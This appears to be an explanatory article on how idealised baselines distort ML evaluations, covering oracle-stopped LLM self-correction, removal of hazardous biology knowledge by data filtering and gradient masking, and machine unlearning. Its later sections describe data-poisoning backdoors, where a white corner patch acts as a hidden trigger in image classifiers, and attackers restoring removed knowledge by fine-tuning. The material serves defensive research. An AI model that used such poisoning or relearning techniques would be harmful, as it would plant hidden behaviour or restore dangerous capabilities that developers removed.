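For a question with m options and k rounds of guessing, the expected score is a + (1 − a) × k/(m − 1) for k up to m − 1, where a is the accuracy before any guessing. A yes-or-no question has only one alternative, so one round is enough for a perfect score. StrategyQA, one of the tests Kim and colleagues used, consists of yes-or-no questions. RCI with oracle stopping raised accuracy on it from 48.8% to 61.8%, but a program that switched its answer whenever the oracle kept the loop going would have scored 100%.

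Maths problems with open-ended answers have no equally simple guessing control. Huang and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies, because a program that generates random numbers would eventually produce the right answer, and the oracle would stop it there. The useful control here is to let the baseline retry under the same stopping rule, as Shinn and colleagues did.

### More answers and better instructions

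Comparisons of self-correction can also be unfair without an oracle. A common fault is letting the method use more computation than the baseline. Each round of review and revision adds two calls to the model, so the method uses five calls after two rounds, compared with one for the first answer.

Huang and colleagues examined this problem in multi-agent debate, where several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Three copies of GPT-3.5 produce nine responses to each question when there are two rounds of debate. They compared debate with majority voting, which means asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Majority voting needs no labels, so it is a deployable baseline.

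| Responses per question | Debate, GSM8K | Majority voting, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

A single answer scored 76.7%, debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, and a vote among nine responses scored 88.2%. An earlier study had compared debate with a vote among only three responses, which makes debate look slightly better than voting.

A weak first prompt can also make self-correction appear to help. In a test of Self-Refine, another 2023 method, a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the later feedback identified the missing ones. Self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 at the start to include every concept, its first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

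Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found the same fault in research on harmful responses. Studies often generated the first response without asking the model to avoid harm, then asked it to remove any it found. A developer could have put that request in the first prompt. Huang and colleagues are more hopeful about self-correction for safety, because models can judge whether a response is inappropriate more reliably than they can find errors in their reasoning. Models may be able to remove harmful content on review, but we can't measure how much the review adds if the first prompt never asked them to avoid harm.

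### When a real check exists

For some tasks, a developer can check an answer without knowing it in advance. If a programming task comes with tests that specify what the program should do, a computer can run each attempt and stop when the tests pass. Huang and colleagues call this a perfect verifier. Oracle stopping then fairly represents a check that users will have, and the error messages can also guide the next attempt.

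However, the tests must be available to the user. Shinn and colleagues criticised several earlier programming methods for relying on the benchmark's own test cases, and had their agent write its own tests instead. Tests can also miss bugs, causing the loop to stop at a faulty program, so researchers should score the final program on separate tests. In another part of the Reflexion study, the agent performed household tasks in a text-based simulation and used a simple rule to detect signs of failure, such as repeating an action several times with the same result. It completed 130 of 134 tasks. This is better evidence of how the method would perform in deployment than the HotpotQA result, because the rule needs no answer key.

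Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the literature and classified RCI's reasoning tests and Reflexion's use of reference answers as unrealistic. For realistic experiments, they ask whether the first answer was the best that the available resources allowed. If a method uses a search engine only to correct its answers, the gain may come from the search engine, which could have helped with the first answer too. Running code can't easily help with the first answer, because the model has to write a program before there is a result to use.

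They concluded that self-correction works in three situations:

- Reliable outside feedback is available, for example from running code or from software that checks formal proofs.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback or make corrections, often with more than 100,000 examples.
- Checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a list of politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

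They found no major study that showed prompting alone to work under fair conditions on general tasks.

### What newer models do

The 2023 scores are now of historical interest, since much stronger models have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Later results are more favourable to self-correction, though they vary widely. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, Self-Refine gained 5.3 points on GSM8K, while RCI gained 0.5 points there and lost 3.7 on CommonSenseQA. Reflexion gained 3.4 points on GSM8K with external tools and lost 18.8 without them. DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, gained little from further correction. They suggest that such models already check their work while producing the first answer.

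Their largest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. This gain should be interpreted with care because the first score was below the 25% expected from blind guessing among GPQA's usual four options. Many answers may have failed for reasons other than poor reasoning, such as a format that the scoring program could not read. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) explains that if the program can extract more answers after revision than before, accuracy rises even when the model's reasoning is no better. The paper gives a way to separate changes in format from changes in content.

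*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models without an oracle. The gains were largest on SAT problems, where the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula holds. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%.

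Stav and colleagues also reported how many answers changed in each direction, so the gain that oracle stopping would have produced can be calculated. With one round of revision, that gain is the share of questions that went from wrong to right. The last column below is calculated from their figures; they did not report it themselves. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning problems, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions. All columns are in percentage points.

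| Model and test | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Actual gain | Gain with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 14.5 | 0.4 | +14.1 | +14.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 15.0 | 8.5 | +6.5 | +15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 10.6 | 9.3 | +1.2 | +10.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 12.8 | 13.3 | −0.5 | +12.8 |

On SAT, an oracle would barely change the result, because the models rarely change a right answer to a wrong one when they can check it themselves. On HLE, it would make Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain look more than eight times as large as it was. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on BBEH, it would turn a slight loss into a gain of almost 13 points. Oracle stopping can therefore still mislead researchers about newer models, especially on tasks where the models cannot check their own answers.

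In other recent work, the benefit also depends on the task. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) reports modest gains on one set of medical questions and limited or negative effects on two others, with no guarantee that more rounds of reflection will help. Stav and colleagues found larger average gains on the kinds of BBEH problem whose answers were easier to verify. But they compared self-correction, which used two or three calls to the model, with a single answer. They left majority voting for future work, so their results do not show whether self-correction is the best use of the extra calls.

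## Removing dangerous knowledge, compared with a perfect data filter

The oracle in the self-correction experiments helped the method being tested. In research on removing dangerous knowledge from language models, the competing method usually gets the ideal information, so new methods tend to look worse than they are. That competing method is data filtering, in which a developer removes documents about topics such as biological weapons and trains the model on the rest. Most leading developers already filter their data in some way. Developers can instead remove knowledge from a finished model, but an attacker with a copy of that model can often restore the knowledge with a little extra training, called fine-tuning.

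### What a perfect filter assumes

Recall is the share of harmful documents that a filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful. A perfect filter scores 100% on both, so it removes every harmful document and no useful ones.

A perfect document filter also assumes that each document is either entirely harmful or entirely harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a case where the equivalent assumption about French failed. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. A document filter would have had to delete a lot of English to keep the French out.

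Even a filter that could remove single words would need a correct rule for which words to remove. Real filters look for text about a dangerous subject, whereas the "platonic ideal" described in the same paper would remove exactly the text that makes a model more capable of harm, some of which may not mention the subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that some unsafe skills, such as attacking computer systems, are closely intertwined with useful ones, such as defending them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that some may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. It is unclear what a perfect filter would remove in these cases.

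### What a real filter removes

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on web text after filtering out biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed technical terms, or 8.42% of the total. On a labelled test set, it flagged 98% of the documents that needed removing (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged needed removing (its precision). Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite these figures as evidence that accurate filtering is hard.

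The test set held 30,330 documents, of which 10,809 were on the target subject. The published percentages imply that the list caught about 10,615 of these, missed 194, and also removed about 13,500 of the 19,521 harmless documents, or 69%. That share is far higher than the share of harmless web text the list removed, because the test set's harmless documents included many biology papers and 6,637 web pages that the list had already flagged.

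Precision also depends on how common the target is. If π is the share of documents on the target subject, R is the recall, and F is the share of harmless documents that the filter removes, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In the test set, π was 36%, far higher than on the web. O'Brien and colleagues did not report precision at the web's true rate, but it can be estimated from their data. They had a language model label about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, and it judged 8,538 (about 11%) to be on the target subject. The table applies both precision figures to the 410 million documents in the main training set.

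| Documents | At the test set's precision (44%) | At the language model's estimate (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 34.5 million | 34.5 million |
| Removed and on target | 15.2 million | 3.9 million |
| Removed but harmless | 19.3 million | 30.6 million |

The list therefore probably removed about eight harmless documents for every harmful one, whereas the headline precision implies fewer than two. The estimate of eight assumes that the language model classified documents correctly and that the 75,000 documents were typical of those flagged.

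The recall figure has a different weakness. The list had already flagged every web page in the test set that the language model labelled, so it could not miss any of them. All 194 misses were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. O'Brien and colleagues did not label a sample of the pages that the list let through, so the list's recall on ordinary web text is unknown. If it was also 98%, about 80,000 harmful documents stayed in the training data.

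These figures describe one setting of one filter. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to miss as little hazardous text as possible and accepted the loss of harmless text. When they added a trained classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, to recheck the flagged documents, the combined filter removed only 0.94% of the training set. Even the heavier filtering, which used the word list alone, did little visible damage to general performance. The resulting model averaged 55.5% on four general tests, compared with 56.1% for an unfiltered model. Its accuracy on hazardous biology was 29.9%, down from 39.7% without filtering and close to the 25% expected from guessing.

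A filter can also work better on artificial test documents than on real training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, had no labelled documents for a filter aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they had a language model write some. The best classifier on these documents had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96. But when they used it to double-check another classifier's decisions on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones. The filter they chose had a lower F1 score, 0.94, but it cut accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removes a third of the model's lead over guessing.

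### How Selective Gradient Masking works

Shilov and colleagues wanted a method that still works when a classifier misses harmful documents. Their Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) is a version of gradient routing, the technique that Cloud and colleagues tested in the grid world with diamonds and ghosts. It relies on the way a network learns. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient for every parameter, which indicates how to change that parameter to improve the model's predictions. SGTM controls which parameters change:

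1. Before training, the developer reserves a small share of the parameters in each layer for the unwanted knowledge.
2. When the model reads text labelled as harmful, the program sets the gradients of all the other parameters to zero, so that only the reserved ones learn from it.
3. When the model reads text confidently labelled as harmless, the program switches the reserved parameters off. The rest of the network learns to manage without them.
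4. When the model reads text with no confident label, it trains in the normal way.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what they learned.

A harmful document that the classifier misses falls under step 4, where any parameter may learn from it. Cloud and colleagues conjectured that the reserved parameters would still absorb most of this knowledge because they already specialise in the subject. Shilov and colleagues found some support for this when they fed unlabelled text to a trained model. Text on the unwanted subject changed the reserved parameters much more than other text did. But both kinds of text changed the remaining parameters by similar amounts, so the size of the changes doesn't fully explain why the method works.

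### Spanish stories and a known number of errors

Shilov and colleagues used data whose correct labels they knew, so that they could control the number of labelling errors exactly. They had a language model translate short English children's stories into Spanish, then trained a model with 64 million parameters on both versions. Spanish stood in for the dangerous knowledge, and they reserved about 3% of the units in each layer for Spanish.

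They scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. A successful method produces a high loss on Spanish and a low loss on English. They compared SGTM with a perfect filter, with a filter that missed a random 1% of the Spanish, and with no filter at all.

With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM's final Spanish loss was almost the same as the perfect filter's and higher than the 99% filter's. Its English was somewhat worse, about level with that of the 99% filter's model after 80% of its training. But at any given level of English, SGTM knew less Spanish than the 99% filter's model, so being a weaker model overall does not fully explain its higher Spanish loss.

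The researchers then increased the share of Spanish that the labels missed. As that share rose, filtered models quickly became better at Spanish, while models trained with SGTM improved slowly. SGTM removed more knowledge of Spanish than the filter at every error rate above zero.

They also converted the remaining knowledge into an amount of text. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words). It ended up no better at Spanish than an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 Spanish tokens along with the English. They call the ratio of these numbers leakage:

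leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

A filter's leakage is always 1, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. To let through only 965,000 of the 718 million Spanish tokens, a filter would need 99.87% recall. SGTM achieved the same result with labels that had 80% recall.

The leakage figure may be somewhat too low. Deleting parameters can make a model assign unreasonably low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if some knowledge survives. For their main results, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting every model's output with correctly labelled text in both languages. They did not apply the correction when they calculated leakage, and an inflated loss would convert to too few tokens, making the leakage look smaller.

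### Why the perfect filter understates the method

Shilov and colleagues do not expect SGTM to beat a perfect filter. SGTM is meant to produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on Spanish, and the perfectly filtered model never was. SGTM can therefore at best match the filter at removing Spanish, and it leaves the model worse at English.

If a developer's labels miss 1% of the Spanish, the filter it can actually deploy catches only 99%. SGTM removes more Spanish than that filter does, but this advantage does not show up in a comparison with a perfect filter.

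The same is true if both methods get perfect labels. In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues varied the share of Spanish that the labels caught and the share of English they wrongly marked as Spanish. SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than filtering except when the labels caught all the Spanish, and its lead was especially large when they caught between 40% and 80%. Its disadvantage in English was greatest when the labels were nearly perfect, and shrank as they got worse. With perfect labels, SGTM has its largest disadvantage in English and no advantage in removing Spanish, so an experiment with only perfect labels would give a developer no reason to use it.

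These experiments also favour SGTM because the missed stories were a random sample. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text (structured error), and the reserved parameters may never learn to absorb those kinds. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) points out this difference and uses monitors with systematic blind spots instead.

For step 3, SGTM also had a pool of English stories that was certain to contain no Spanish, however bad the other labels became. A developer might be able to assemble such a pool from trusted sources, but the experiments do not show what happens if some harmful text gets into it. When the labels wrongly marked English stories as Spanish, the filtered model trained on less text. A real developer would probably replace the lost stories, which would make the filter a stronger baseline.

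### Removing biology from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They took their labels from Wikipedia's own classifier, which gave each article one subject and classed 3.7% of the text as biology. Articles on other subjects also contain some biology, so the labels were imperfect even without added errors.

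The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on more text about the remaining subjects.

The table expresses each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary, unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 95% less computation. A negative penalty means the unfiltered model would have needed more computation. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps it took to bring each model's knowledge of biology back to the unfiltered model's level.

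| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and did much less damage to related subjects than the strict filter. At the same loss on other subjects, SGTM left less biology knowledge in the model than either filter did. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with military topics instead of biology.

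The paper reports that SGTM reduced general knowledge by the equivalent of 5% less computation in some places and 6% in others. Both figures compare SGTM with an unfiltered model, which is the wrong baseline for a developer who has already decided to remove biology. The weak filter improved general knowledge by the equivalent of 10% more computation than the unfiltered model. Compared with that filter, SGTM's general knowledge was about as good as that of a model trained with 14% less computation (0.95/1.10 ≈ 0.86). This gap would probably be smaller for a rarer subject, because filtering it out would free less training time for other text.

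The relearning results do not show a clear advantage for SGTM over filtering. Shilov and colleagues emphasise that restoring biology knowledge took seven times as many steps with SGTM as with RMU, which removes knowledge after training and took only 50 steps to undo. But restoring it took 325 steps with the weak filter and 350 with the strict one, so SGTM's lead over a deployable filter was at most 8%.

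Part of that lead could come from SGTM's slightly worse general knowledge, since a weaker model might also relearn more slowly. To check this, the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge was about as weak as SGTM's, and fine-tuned them from there. SGTM then resisted relearning about as long as the weak filter did. Its loss on biology also fell faster at first, which suggests it had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

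### What the Wikipedia test leaves open

Both filters follow Wikipedia's category boundaries, but a developer could instead use the scores the classifier gives each article for every subject. A filter could then remove chemistry articles with high biology scores and keep the rest. This might remove more biology than the weak filter while losing less chemistry than the strict one. Shilov and colleagues did not test such a filter, so SGTM's lead over these two may overstate its lead over the best available filter.

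The classifier that labelled the training data also chose the test articles, so the biology score covers only articles it recognised as biology. If it consistently misses some part of the subject, perhaps biology in articles about farming, those articles aren't labelled as biology during training and are also missing from the biology test. No one knows how much biology the labels missed, so this experiment, unlike the Spanish one, can't show how much labelling error SGTM tolerates.

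The models were also too small to answer questions about dangerous subjects, so the researchers relied on loss. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging results from larger experiments with a related method, GRAM, which uses gradient routing to put each sensitive subject in its own removable module. The "gold standard" for comparison was models trained separately on filtered data. With full labels, GRAM closely matched those models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

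On children's stories sorted by topic, for example, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep and filtering scored 0.96, where 1 is the score of an unfiltered model. GRAM's advantage under full labels is that it needed one training run instead of five. In a test at 800 million parameters with only some of the sensitive text labelled, GRAM removed far more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did. As with SGTM, the comparison under full labels does not show this benefit.

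### A stronger competitor: filtering single tokens

The filters in the Wikipedia experiment removed whole articles. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens, trying to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. At the same loss on medicine, removing tokens did less damage to biology than removing documents did.

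The difference was large in their biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. After document filtering, a model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. After token removal, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth. To make a model relearn medicine, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Token removal was thus nearly nine times as resistant as document filtering, while SGTM's largest lead over a document filter was 8%. The models and subjects differ too much to rank the methods, but the contrast shows why comparing SGTM with a token filter would be valuable.

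Token filtering is sensitive to bad labels too. Rathi and Radford started with their best classifier, which disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, then added errors by flipping labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, although further increases mattered less. The reference labels came from an automatic procedure and also contained mistakes, so none of these filters was perfect.

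A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold to remove anything remotely suspicious. Rathi and Radford found that this could work well even with a weak classifier, provided the model being trained was large enough to learn useful subjects from the remaining data, although it lowered performance on everything else. A fair test of SGTM should allow this tradeoff when filtering, because a developer would not have to accept a fixed share of missed documents. The appendix in which Shilov and colleagues vary both kinds of error comes closest to such a test, since each threshold of a real classifier corresponds to some point in their results.

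### Making knowledge harder to relearn

A perfect filter would ensure that a model learns nothing from harmful documents, but it is not necessarily the best possible protection against fine-tuning, because the model can still learn the material quickly later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make that later learning harder. They removed the documents with the most strongly medical content, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them.

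They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model's loss on medical papers down to the unfiltered model's. The table shows results for their largest models, which have about 1 billion parameters. The two middle columns give the change in loss relative to an unfiltered model, so lower is better. The last column gives how many million tokens of medical text the attacker needed, so higher is better.

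| Method | General text | Biology questions | Text needed to relearn medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 |
| Token filter | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 |
| Document filter, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 |

DETER made the attacker use about 20 times as much text as document filtering did, with a moderate additional loss in biology. The protection was still small, since the attacker needed only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the model's training tokens. Token filtering was about twice as resistant as document filtering here, whereas Rathi and Radford's results imply a ninefold difference. Token filtering's strength as a competitor therefore depends heavily on how researchers set up both filters.

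All the methods in this comparison relied on real classifiers, so DETER's lead does not come from perfect labels. But Glarou and Jaggi did not vary classifier quality or compare DETER with SGTM. They point out that if a filter wrongly removes a useful document, the model can't learn from it, and if DETER then selects that document for a backward step, it could also make the model worse at the subject. DETER may therefore depend more on accurate labels than filtering does, in which case a test with perfect labels would overstate its advantage.

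## Unlearning measured against a model retrained from scratch

A data filter works before training, but developers sometimes discover a problem with their data only afterwards. A customer may demand the deletion of personal records, or an engineer may find that someone planted sabotaged images in the training set. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. The chosen data is called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is called the retain set.

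Researchers usually judge an unlearning method by how closely its result matches a model trained from scratch on only the retain set. This is the right reference for a deletion request. But if the developer has found only part of some harmful data, the retrained model still learns from the rest, and an unlearning method can get a perfect score by matching that model's harmful behaviour.

### Why retraining became the reference

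Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patient records, and 100 patients then ask it to delete theirs. The forget set is exactly those 100 records. If the hospital discards the model and trains a new one on the other 9,900 records, the deleted records cannot have influenced the new model.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Unlearning is therefore formally defined as exact if it is as likely as retraining to produce any given model. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) notes that retraining meets this definition automatically.

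Retraining a large model for every request would cost too much, so most researchers look for cheaper methods that come close. A common definition of "close" has two tolerances, ε and δ. For every set R of possible models, it requires

Pr(unlearned model in R) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model in R) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If both tolerances are zero, unlearning is exact.

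Checking only whether the model now fails on the forget set is simpler but can mislead, because a model can be right about examples it never saw. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". A model will call it a chair only if it trained on that label. It would probably recognise a correctly labelled cat whether or not it trained on that photograph, so deleting an ordinary cat photograph should change very little. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model can also score low on the forget set by refusing to answer, even if it has kept everything it learned.

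The retrained model shows how much forgetting to expect from an unlearning method. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, removed one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories from an image classifier. The model retrained without that category never gave it as an answer. Yet a simple classifier trained on the retrained model's internal features recognised 77% of the category's images, presumably because features learned from the other nine categories also help to distinguish the tenth. An unlearning method should therefore aim for 77% on this test. The figure was 94% for the original model and 92% for a method that retrains it with random labels on the category's images. That method never identified the category correctly in its own answers, so it had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

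Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, found the same weakness on a larger scale when they removed 100 categories from models trained on ImageNet. Some methods gave answers much like the retrained model's, but all of them remained closer to the original model internally.

### When developers find only part of the harmful data

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied developers who learn that some of their training data is corrupt but can identify only some of the corrupt examples. Let S_m be the full manipulated set and S_f the part that the developer has identified. The identified fraction is

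α = |S_f| / |S_m|

α is 1 for a deletion request but will usually be lower for sabotage or labelling errors. The retain set then still contains manipulated examples, much as filtered data still contains documents that the filter missed.

They tested two kinds of manipulation on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

- In poisoning, they turned a small patch in the bottom-right corner of some images white and gave all of those images the same label. A model trained on them learns to assign that label to any image with the patch, so an attacker can use the patch as a hidden trigger.
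- In interclass confusion, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar categories, such as cats and dogs.

They manipulated 1% of the training images, except in the confusion test on CIFAR-10, which needed 10% to show a clear effect. They then measured accuracy on the affected kinds of image, using correct labels, and on all other images.

The evaluation included retraining and four methods that need less compute. One simply continues training the model on the retain set alone. Bad Teacher trains the model to give random answers on the forget set. Scrub pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set and preserves its behaviour elsewhere. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set.

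Retraining worked best when the researchers had identified every manipulated example. In the confusion test, it improved steadily as they identified more. In the poisoning test, the manipulated images made up only 1% of the training data, but identifying 80% of them was not enough for retraining to remove the harm.

SSD removed the poisoning when only 10% of the manipulated images had been identified, and it took under 2 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining. But it lowered accuracy on unaffected images by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, and it did nothing to correct interclass confusion. Goel and colleagues attribute the different results on the two faults to how the network stores them. A few parameters had an outsized role in the response to the white patch, so SSD could find and shrink them, whereas the confusion between cats and dogs involved many parameters,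 none of which stood out.

The identified examples were a random sample, as in the experiment with Spanish stories. This is realistic if developers carefully inspect a random part of their data. If developers find only the most obvious cases, SSD may miss the rest, and the experiment would overstate SSD's advantage over retraining.

### A perfect score for a harmful model

Suppose an attacker poisons 500 images in a training set of 50,000, and the developer identifies 400 of them. The supposedly clean model is then retrained on the remaining 49,600 images, 100 of which are poisoned. That can be enough to teach it the trigger. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2% of the training data, which is 100 images in a set of 50,000.

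The table gives invented but plausible figures for how often the trigger works. Method A imitates retraining perfectly, and Method B removes most of the harm. The last two columns give the difference, in percentage points, from each possible reference.

| Model | Trigger works | Difference from model retrained without the 400 | Difference from model retrained without all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 2 | 97 |
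| Retrained without the 400 | 96% | 0 | 95 |
| Method A | 96% | 0 | 95 |
| Method B | 4% | 92 | 3 |
| Retrained without all 500 | 1% | 95 | 0 |

If researchers use the model retrained without the 400 as their reference, Method A gets a perfect score and Method B appears to fail. Even the unchanged original model scores almost perfectly. The retrained model still has the fault that the methods were supposed to remove, so using it as the reference overstates the success of methods that resemble it and penalises a method that does better.

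Comparing the methods with a model retrained without all 500 images ranks them correctly. This model is an idealised baseline because the developer doesn't know which 100 images are missing from the list and so can't train it. Experimenters can, because they planted the images. Like other ideal competitors, it does not exaggerate any method's success.

But the method must work from the 400 poisoned images that a developer would have identified. If the experimenters also give it the full list of 500, Method A imitates a truly clean model, and the trigger works only 1% of the time. In deployment, with 400 identified, the trigger would work 96% of the time. Giving Method A the full list therefore overstates what it can do, even when it is compared with the correct reference.

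### Methods that do better than retraining

Several newer methods aim to correct harm that retraining would leave in place. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that the risk depends on how much the corrupt examples have in common. A model can learn a white patch shared by 100 images and apply that pattern to new images. It may also memorise unrelated wrong labels on 100 images, but those mistakes will have little effect on how it handles other images.

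REM first adds spare parameters to the finished model and makes the original parameters forget the identified corrupt examples. It then trains on all the data again, steering corrupt examples towards the spare parameters, and deletes these parameters. As with Selective Gradient Masking, the hope is that the deleted parameters will also have absorbed the corrupt examples that nobody identified.

Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images in three ways: random wrong labels, confusion between two categories, and poisoning. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three kinds of corruption and over the fraction of corrupted images identified, from 10% to 100%.

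| Method | Corrupted images, scored with correct labels | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 |
| Scrub | 47.1 | 90.7 |
| Retraining | 53.6 | 90.5 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 |

REM corrected far more of the damage than retraining did, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. If the researchers had scored each method by its closeness to the retrained model, they would have counted REM's 27.6-point lead as an error. They also tested an idealised version of REM that had the full list of corrupt examples when it assigned the spare parameters. The ordinary version performed nearly as well, so lacking the full list made little difference in these tests.

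*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes CUTS, a method that does not use the original training data. The developer makes a small set of new examples with the suspected fault, such as random wrong labels, and trains the model on them to make the fault worse. CUTS calculates how this changed the parameters, then moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction. The researchers compared the result with an oracle trained only on the clean part of the data. When 60% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong at random, CUTS raised one model's accuracy from 51.9% to 91.8%, compared with 98.4% for the oracle. The PGR is 86%, with the corrupted model as the floor and the oracle as the ceiling.

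In that experiment, the new examples had exactly the same kind of error as the training data. On Clothing1M, a dataset with real labelling errors, the researchers did not know the pattern of errors and assumed it was random. CUTS raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%, while ordinary training on a small set of correct labels reached 71.6%. The datasets differ in other ways, but the smaller gain suggests that CUTS may depend on knowing what kind of error to imitate. Correct labels cost more to obtain, so a developer without them might still choose CUTS.

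RELOAD, from Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, addresses a different problem. Most unlearning methods need the forget set, so a company has to keep the very records that a customer wants it to delete. RELOAD instead saves the total gradient for all the training data at the end of training. Subtracting the gradient for the retain set leaves the gradient for the deleted records:

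gradient(forget set) = gradient(all data) − gradient(retain set)

The company can then delete the records at once, though it must still know which ones to exclude from the retain set. In deletion tests, Newatia and colleagues compared RELOAD with a retrained model. After they removed a random 10% of CIFAR-100, RELOAD's accuracy on the forget set was within 0.3 percentage points of the retrained model's. For corrupted data, they instead measured accuracy on the affected images. RELOAD performed well on poisoned CIFAR-10 images when only 10% of them had been identified, although Bad Teacher did better on CIFAR-100 but needed much more computation.

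### The question a retrained model answers

Yoon and colleagues defend retraining as the reference for deletion requests, where the question is whether the model behaves as if it had never trained on the specified records. Closeness to a retrained model measures this directly, and the records to leave out are known from the request.

One objection is that a retrained model may still reveal the deleted information. If a newspaper article in the retain set reports the same facts as a deleted record, the model can learn them from the article. Yoon and colleagues reply that a correctly unlearned model should then be able to reproduce them too, because the company is still allowed to use the article. A company that wants its model never to output those facts has a different goal and needs a different test. A retrained model may also give a made-up answer because it lacks the deleted information,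 but that is a normal consequence of deletion.

Comparison with a retrained model can be a stricter standard than testing whether the model still reveals the removed data. Suppose a company trains a model on another developer's worked maths solutions without permission and must later remove their influence. The model might stop reproducing the solutions but keep the general skill it gained from them. If a model retrained without the solutions lacks that skill, the company has not finished unlearning by this standard.

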